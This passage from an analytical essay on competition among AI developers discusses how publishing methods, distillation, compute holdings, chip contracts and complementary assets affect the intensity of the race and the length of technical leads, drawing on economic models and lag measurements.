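Publication also affects how many labs can compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms, each of which splits its part between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches its goal. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

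In Gan's model, the number of labs makes no difference under full and immediate publication, because the hurdle is *r* for any *N*. Under partial openness it makes a considerable difference. If openness halves κ, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 4.5% a month. If it also enables a fourth lab to compete, the hurdle goes back up to 5.8%, and with a fifth it is 6.9%. (Here each new lab brings its own compute. If labs had to share a fixed supply of chips, the effect on speed could be smaller.)

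Labs in these models don't choose whether to publish, but in *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) that is their only choice. A lab's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival. A lab that opens its work gets benefits from outsiders, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits, but its rivals also learn from the work. Opening the work raises the lab's payoff if it adds more to the lab's own progress than to its best rival's.

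Suppose that three labs stand at 10, 8 and 4 on a scale of progress, and that each would gain 1 from outsiders by opening its work. If the third lab opens its work, it rises to 5, while the leader learns little from it and rises to, say, 10.3. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 5.3, so the third lab will open its work. If the leader opens its work, it rises to 11, but the second lab may learn enough to reach 10. That would cut the leader's margin from 2 to 1, so the leader will keep its work closed.

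Mladenovic and colleagues do not model how hard the labs work, so their result cannot show whether openness makes a race less intense. But it suggests that the labs that publish voluntarily will mostly be those whose secrets give them little advantage. When these labs publish, the leader's know-how stays private, and other laggards may find it easier to stay in the race. Gan's result holds only if the leader publishes too, and in the model of Mladenovic and colleagues the leader would usually be the first to stop publishing.

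### Whether the last stage will be open

If developers expect the winner to stop publishing just before building the most valuable system, years of earlier open research bring competitors to the last stage closer together but do not reduce the gap between the winner's prize and everyone else's.

Suppose that two developers compete for a system that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser if the winner keeps the method secret. If the winner publishes promptly, it gets 70 and the loser gets 30, so the gap is 40. Let *q* be the probability that the leader closes at the end. The expected gap is then

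*100q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 60q*

The developers are level because they have published all their earlier work. In Tullock's contest with a decisiveness of 1, they together spend half the expected gap. In the earlier example of secrecy, where the leader's effort counted four times as much as its rival's, the two together spent 32.

| Chance that the leader closes (*q*) | Expected gap | Total effort, two level rivals | Total effort, four level rivals |
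|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 26 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 76 | 38 | 57 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

With two rivals, early openness reduces effort only if the rivals think the chance of later closure is below 40%. If early openness has also attracted two more competitors, their estimate must be below about 4%.

A single *q* does not reflect that each developer knows more about its own plans than about its rivals'. A developer that intends to keep its findings secret if it wins, but expects its rival to publish, would get 100 by winning and 30 by losing, a gap of 70. A developer that has bound itself to publish, but expects its rival to keep its findings secret, would get 70 by winning and nothing by losing, also a gap of 70. Each developer's promise to publish therefore achieves only half of the possible reduction in its own gap, and the other half depends on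 its rival's promise. The promise also reduces the rival's gap, because the rival would now get more if it lost.

In the example, the leader gains 30 by breaking such a promise at the last stage. If a developer stops publishing earlier, the others may stop too, and it loses access to their findings. By the last stage, it no longer needs those findings. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would similarly fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

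A leader might also stop sharing for good reasons. In the slides, Bostrom recommended openness for now, but he also recommended that developers create the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them is safe. Rivals who take that advice seriously should expect a high *q*, even if developers are sincere about publishing today. He also recommended a credible commitment to share AI's benefits and influence, which would limit the prize gap even after the research became secret.

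Past openness is weak evidence of future openness. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies when a firm should delay or conceal a result halfway through a two-stage race. It notes that firms may disclose results to show their strength, scare off cautious competitors or prevent others from patenting the same thing. None of these is a reason for a firm to keep publishing once it is about to win.

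Rivals may also not notice when a leader stops sharing its findings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose internal capabilities become visible only some time after they are developed. According to Gan's summary, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A developer that publishes the method behind every product it sells can still have a much better unreleased system, and its competitors would have to race as if it did.

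Tan describes a similar problem with inspections that let each player see how far the other has progressed. Inspections make the race less intense while both players are far from the goal, but near the end a player that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

In the example, such an agreement leads to less spending than openness about methods does. Suppose the developers keep their methods secret but the winner must hand over 30 of its 100. The gap is 40, the same as if the winner had published. But the developers are still not level, so the leader's effort counts four times as much and together they spend 12.8, compared with 20 under complete openness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, the agreement would reduce *e* without reducing Δ. The winner would have just as much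 reason to break a promise to pay as a promise to publish. However, developers could write the payment into a contract before anyone knows who will win, and a court can enforce a debt more easily than it can check whether a laboratory has disclosed everything it knows.

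## How long a technical lead lasts once the method is known

Disclosure can remove only the know-how part of the prize gap, and the size of that part depends on how soon rivals would learn the method anyway. If the second baker could work out the recipe in a month by tasting the loaf, the first baker would lose only a month's head start by pinning the recipe to the shop door. Economists have asked firms in older industries how long such head starts last, and several organisations now measure them in AI.

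### Leads in older industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast their secrets leaked. Within about a year, rivals generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked. They took 12 to 18 months on average to learn that a firm had decided to develop something, so they usually knew about a longer project before it was finished.

Bringing a good copy to market takes longer than learning how the original works. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how long a competitor would need to copy an innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major new product without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business, and less than a year in only 25. For a typical unpatented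 product, the median was less than a year in 85.

Copying was also expensive. In 105 of 127 lines of business, a firm copying a major unpatented product had to spend more than half of what the innovator had spent on research. When the executives rated ways of learning about a rival's new product on a seven-point scale, they rated their own independent research highest (5.0), followed by taking the product apart (4.8). Publications and technical meetings scored 4.1, about the same as hiring the rival's researchers. A firm that had read about a product apparently still had much of the work to do.

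Patents offer a rough test of how disclosure affects copying, because a firm must publish how its invention works to get one. Patents usually made copying slower and more expensive, as intended. But for each type of innovation, between two and fourteen industries reported that patents made copying cheaper or faster. These industries were also disproportionately likely to complain that patent documents reveal too much.

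Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American research laboratories in 1994. They asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each form of protection had worked for. Firms often protect one innovation in several ways. For new products, the averages were 53% for lead time and 51% for secrecy, but only 35% for patents. Complementary assets, the things besides the method that a firm needs to profit from it, averaged 46% for manufacturing and 43% for sales and service. For new production processes, which competitors cannot buy and take apart, secrecy came first at 51% and lead time fell to 38%.

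A method for training AI is more like a production process than a product, since customers see what the model writes but not how the developer trained it. Secrecy should therefore protect it fairly well. However, the survey counts all innovations equally, so it cannot show which form of protection was worth the most money.

Cohen and colleagues also found that industries that relied on lead time tended to rely on complementary assets. This fits the idea that firms use a head start to build production and sales before copies arrive.

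### How methods spread between AI developers

AI developers, like other firms, learn from one another through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy small competitors as easily as small competitors can copy them, especially when the small ones release their models. Developers may also share suppliers. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that American data companies sell training tasks to Chinese laboratories, possibly including many that American frontier labs use.

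Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done. Once one laboratory has demonstrated a breakthrough, others can pursue it with less fear of wasting effort, and they may need only a few hints about the method.

A small academic team set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, when only the outline of its design was public. They did not know its exact architecture, the measures of error used to train it, or DeepMind's other training innovations. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that they used about half as much computing power as DeepMind. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day the academics published theirs, so the details could only help them close the remaining gap of about ten points,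 though those may be the points that matter to a biologist who needs an accurate structure.

The second example is commercial. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the training recipe secret, but outsiders had clues. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) mention the hiring of Noam Brown, a specialist in the area, and an earlier paper on process rewards, a method that gives a model credit for each correct step of a solution. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer.

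The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after the preview of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 was still somewhat weaker on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after the preview. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic needed little more than the news that the idea worked.

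### What distillation saves

AI developers can also learn from a rival's finished model, through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, records its answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, but outsiders can usually collect only the text. Distillation saves effort because the student trains on finished solutions and has to discover fewer of them by trial and error.

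DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model, R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contained about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words). A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so a developer cannot keep shrinking a model without losing some of its abilities.

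How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For models that must do many things well, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a student model may need several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Collecting the data is not a serious obstacle. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of gathering at least 10 million exchanges with its model Claude. That could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

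Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, transfers some of the teacher's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. A leader that sells access to its model is therefore exposed to distillation even if it keeps its methods secret. Keeping the model in-house prevents this, even if the leader publishes its methods. Distillation mostly helps rivals catch up, because they still do not know how to build the next teacher.

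Training on a rival model's answers may not be the main way developers catch up. Lambert considers it a minor factor for Chinese laboratories. His example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai built it by giving the previous version much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. That requires suitable tasks and the systems to run them at scale, and a developer cannot get either by collecting a rival's answers.

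### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI published comparisons in October 2025 and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists its later results. Two government bodies have also measured lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model against American ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

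| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability of open-weight models, 2023–2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability of open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including private tests | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of two open-weight models | 4–7 months |
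| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first closed model of the newest generation | 4.8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of open-weight models | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each level on the index, it counted the months between the first model of any kind to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, but it varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, yet for a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

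For the second figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Both methods count a near tie as catching up. If catching up required a higher score, the four-month lag would be six months. Because this change of definition adds two months, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

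The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's own paper put it three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI put it eight months behind, using a method borrowed from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together.

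CAISI's results suggest that estimates of the lag differ because some come from public tests and others from private ones. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public set of competition mathematics problems but lost by 46% to 63% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The longer lags on private tests are therefore probably closer to what a customer with an unusual problem would notice.

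Lags also differ by skill. On short hacking tasks, AISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure for hacking comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

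Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model and 4.8 months to match the first closed agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer. They report that this lag has halved with each generation. Of these measures, theirs is the closest to the time it takes to imitate a new method.

That trend is based on only three generations, and it depends on which model counts as the first. In that trend, agents start with Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. The leaders also keep improving while the followers catch up with the first model, so the catch-up time could halve while the followers stay just as far behind the newest model.

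### What publication could still remove

All these measurements start when the leader releases a model, but the lead starts earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Lambert thinks Z.ai releases its models within days and keeps improving them during the months that American companies spend on testing. He considers it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have much better models internally than their Chinese competitors. A four-month lag between released models could therefore mean a technical lead of about eight months.

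This makes the date of publication important. Suppose a leader finishes training a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival matches it in September. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run. If the leader publishes its method on the day of release, the rival can be ready in August, only a month earlier than without any publication. If the leader publishes in January, the rival can be ready in April, before the leader's own release. With the eight-month lag that CAISI measured, the rival would not have caught up until the following January, and publication on the day of release would save it five months. (These are best cases, in which the rival has enough chips and the method works the first time.)

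Rivals caught up within months even though the leaders kept most of their recent methods secret, so publishing all of them might shorten the lag by only a few months. Some of the lag would remain because many followers have much less computing power than the leaders. The measurements don't show how much of the lag comes from that disadvantage and how much from missing know-how. They also provide little information about the gaps between closed frontier labs, which may be much closer to one another than open-weight developers are to any of them.

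Publication could still save rivals a lot of money. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs. If leaders published everything, including what failed, followers could skip many of their own experiments. Some developers that cannot afford to compete now might then join the race, which raises total effort in the contest model.

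A lead of a few months may also be worth more than its length suggests. In Mansfield's data, rivals knew how a new product worked within about a year, yet the laboratories that Cohen and colleagues surveyed still ranked lead time among their best protections. An AI developer that leads for four months could sign long contracts in that time. Those contracts count towards the know-how part of the gap, so that part could be large even when the secret does not last long.

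## Computing power as an advantage that disclosure leaves in place

Developers a few months behind the frontier also tend to have far fewer chips than the leaders, and publishing methods would not change that. If compute decides who leads once everyone has the same algorithms, as Bostrom expected, openness would mostly shift the race from research to buying chips, electricity and data centres. Compute would then belong to *A*, the asset part of the prize gap.

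### What developers use compute for

A developer divides its compute between training models, running experiments and serving users. More compute helps with all three, even when the method is public. A developer with more compute can apply the same training recipe to a larger network and more data, which usually produces a better model. If two developers have identical models, the one with twice as many chips can serve more customers or let the model reason for longer about each question. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training.

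A developer finds its next method by running experiments, which in 2024 used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did. Experiments are also the only use of compute whose results a developer can give away. If it publishes those results promptly, rivals with few chips benefit from experiments they could not have run themselves.

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

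| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The largest of these estimates is 2.8 times the smallest. Other developers are much further behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

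### What a shared method does to a tenfold gap

Suppose a leader has 100 chips, a follower has 10, and the leader invents a method that lets each chip do the work of three. While the method is secret, the leader has the equivalent of 300 chips to the follower's 10, a ratio of thirty to one. Once the leader publishes it, the follower has the equivalent of 30, and the ratio returns to ten to one, as it was before the invention.

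These ratios can be converted into rough lags in months. OpenAI's compute about quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. A leader that improves at both rates multiplies its effective compute by 12 a year. If the follower grows at the same pace, a ratio of thirty to one puts it 16 months behind, and ten to one puts it 11 months behind. Publication that narrowed the ratio from thirty to ten would therefore save the follower five months. Most lags measured so far are shorter, between three and eight months. Distillation probably makes up for part of the difference in chips, and the gap in compute for individual training runs may be smaller than the gap in total compute.

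Publishing a method can also increase the leader's advantage, because some methods help more when a developer has more compute. Suppose the leader has 100 chips and the follower has 10. If the new method multiplies the leader's output by six and the follower's by three, the leader will have the equivalent of 600 chips and the follower 30, so the ratio between them will rise from ten to one to twenty to one.

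Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer and the older LSTM it replaced, at a range of sizes and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, switching to even an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The later Transformer improvements they tested helped only modestly, and by about the same amount at every size.

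Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements they considered together made methods about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a developer with a frontier budget, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for one with about a millionth of that budget. On average, the benefit slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers had published the two methods behind most of this difference, so secrecy does not explain why large developers gained more. However, the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolated far beyond what was tested. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes in training data, or the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on more since 2023.

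### How much of a lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and technique in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period accounts for progress that all developers share, and the developer accounts for whatever one company does better than others with the same compute.

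Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, and three times the compute would raise it to 59%. Shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the whole period, but the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

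These percentages describe how the frontier moved, not who is ahead at a given time. The 5,000-fold increase took about two years, while the five laboratories in the table differed by less than threefold at a single date. Gaps in compute that small may not determine how the laboratories rank. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), judged it to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding by AI agents the following May.

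Technique also varies a great deal between developers. Mertens and colleagues found that some needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance. That figure compares Microsoft with a group of small developers, and the largest differences are among smaller models, so it is only weak evidence that know-how can outweigh a tenfold gap in chips. For OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), the same estimates imply that each used compute between 5 and 13 times as efficiently as the small developers. The most efficient of the five was therefore nearly three times as efficient as the least, and their compute differed by about the same factor. The estimates are too imprecise to rank these companies, but they suggest that technique and compute could matter about equally between frontier labs.

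This advantage in technique includes private datasets, stronger models to learn from and engineering skill, so publication would transfer only some of it. Efficiency also varied widely between models from the same developer. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Some of these models were probably specialised, but if a company cannot reliably repeat its best results, it cannot publish a complete method for achieving them.

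The data have two important gaps. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind large closed models. When they dropped those models, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models. With ten of these added, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Whether small developers can invent more

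A developer with few chips could still lead if it had better ideas. Barnett catalogued 36 methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time, and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each method. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Capping total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would also have allowed about half. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

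Together with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, this suggests that a method that is cheap to invent can still be expensive to exploit. Eight chips were enough to develop the Transformer, but the developers with the largest budgets gained most from it.

Barnett's figures probably understate the computing power needed to invent a new method. They leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that closed laboratories invented and kept secret. The amount of hardware used in this kind of research roughly doubled each year. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100 chips to develop.

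Gundlach and colleagues point out that having few chips also makes it harder to recognize good methods. A method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in small tests, so a developer with few chips may discard it. Publication would help by showing small developers which ideas had passed tests too large for them to run.

In an essay, Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Having fewer chips gives small developers a reason to use them efficiently, and they can take risks on unproven designs because a failed training run costs them less. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty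 of compute.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that small developers probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. They could take the lead only with new ideas of their own, and Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to find such ideas. If a small developer publishes a better method, the leaders can apply it to ten times as many chips.

### Renting chips, or waiting for them to get cheaper

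Unlike secret methods, chips are for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer that wants more can outbid other users.

Anthropic's purchases in 2026 show how quickly a lead in compute can shrink. In April, OpenAI told investors that its computing infrastructure gave it a structural lead over Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 or 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. By late May, some outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the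 year. Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, from SpaceX, which has a competing AI laboratory.

Buying compute late was expensive for Anthropic but did not keep it out of the race. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the company's stock market filing, which shows that it received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic says such compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Largely because of it, the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On the quarter's revenue of $17 billion, that four-point drop is worth nearly $700 million.

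A developer without that kind of money can wait for AI development to get cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares frontier developers, whose compute spending grows exponentially, with "meek" ones, whose budgets stay fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and from methods that everyone shares.

According to figures that Barnett cites, each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of today's frontier budget could match today's best model in about 20 months if it could use all the new methods, but would need almost nine years with cheaper chips alone. Openness about methods therefore matters a lot to developers on fixed budgets, although the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better methods give small developers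 less than a threefold gain each year.

By the time the fixed-budget developer catches up with today's best model, the leader will have a better one. How much that matters depends on what customers value. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap on that measure eventually disappears, even if the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no limit, the gap generally lasts. (The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.)

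Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Suppose the leader always has 90 times as much as the follower. When the follower's error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, the leader's falls from 5% to 0.5%. For a customer who checks every step, the difference shrinks from five percentage points to half a point. But another customer may want the model to work alone for as long as possible. The length of task a model can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so the leader can always handle tasks twice as long. If the follower could manage one hour at first and the leader two, they can manage ten and twenty after the improvement.

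Even where performance converges, the gap in prizes may stay large. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader can win it with a tiny advantage. Fogelson and colleagues therefore say their theorem does not cover winner-take-all competition. They also warn that gaps on measures with an upper limit widen before they narrow, and may take a long time to close.

### Whether early buyers can shut others out

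An advantage in compute gives developers a reason to hurry only if coming first helps them get it. Google would own more chips than a start-up no matter which of them trained the best model first, so this advantage gives Google no reason to hurry. It also makes the race less even, which reduces effort in Tullock's contest. Compute adds to the prize gap only if the leader or an early buyer gets chips that later buyers can't have, or pays less for chips than later buyers do. AI would then be a case of what Lieberman and Montgomery describe, where early movers capture scarce assets.

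Chips and power are scarce. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, developers have delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States, amid severe shortages of electrical components. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic rents from three of these companies and also competes with them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first.

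A developer could not shut rivals out for long by buying up today's chips. It would have to reserve capacity that nobody has built yet, because the world's stock of AI compute is growing quickly. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, and if it keeps tripling each year, the chips that exist now will make up only a ninth of the total in two years. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2023 was 6% of what it had two years later.

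Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, and some run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Forlini reports that they include $125–150 billion of capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. Some of the power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The power agreements may exclude rivals for longer than the chip leases, because a developer can replace old chips and keep using the same power supply.

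But some of these contracts are not firm. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the roughly $895 billion Anthropic had committed at the time either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back for its own laboratory or offer them to a higher bidder. Booking capacity early can also hurt the buyer. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the fixed commitments would put great pressure on the company's margins if demand slowed. A developer that books capacity years ahead gains an advantage over later buyers only if demand grows faster than supply.

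Scarcity of computing power also affects how much extra spending on the race speeds up AI progress. If two developers each bid 30% more for the same data centres, their spending rises, but neither trains its next model any sooner. Over several years, the higher prices can fund more chip factories and power stations, which can then speed up progress.

So far, developers that need compute have mostly been able to take it from other users, but that may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with a fifth of the total and their share grows 33% a year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A latecomer would then have few other users to outbid, and long contracts signed today could keep it out of the race.

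## Customers, user data and distribution

A rival that knows the leader's method and has rented enough chips still needs customers. By then the leader may have signed up most of them, learned from how they use its model, and built the model into products they open every day. A lead of a few months could then earn the leader money for years, and publishing the method would do little to reduce those earnings.

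### Who profits when others can copy an invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the firms that copy them. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, to the United States in 1973. It lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, introduced the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately and Royal Crown gained little.

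Teece explains such cases mainly by how easily others can copy the invention and by who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to acquire the assets it lacks. If anyone can copy the invention, most of the profit goes to firms that already own those assets.

Some complementary assets give their owners no such power. Running shoes, for example, can be made with general-purpose machinery that a newcomer can also buy. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed specialised repair shops, which a newcomer would have had to build. Teece expected specialised assets to matter less while firms are still trying out different designs, and more once an industry has settled on one design and competes on price.

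Publishing a method can therefore change who profits from it. Suppose a small bakery invents the new loaf and pins up the recipe, while a large bakery already supplies every supermarket in the region. The large bakery may earn more from the loaf than the inventor does. If so, the small bakery's prize gap is negative and it has no reason to hurry, and the large bakery can wait for the recipe.

*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) similarly argues that much of the software for deep learning, the technique behind current AI, is free to use, so a firm needs something else to profit from it, such as a large supply of good data and a distinctive product.

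Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), applied Teece's account to the companies that build large AI models. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep competitors out for long, but they expect a few firms to control the complementary assets and therefore most of the market. They list six such assets:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run a finished model for its users
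- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and other measures of performance
- training data that is not public
- data network effects, in which people's use of a model produces information that improves it

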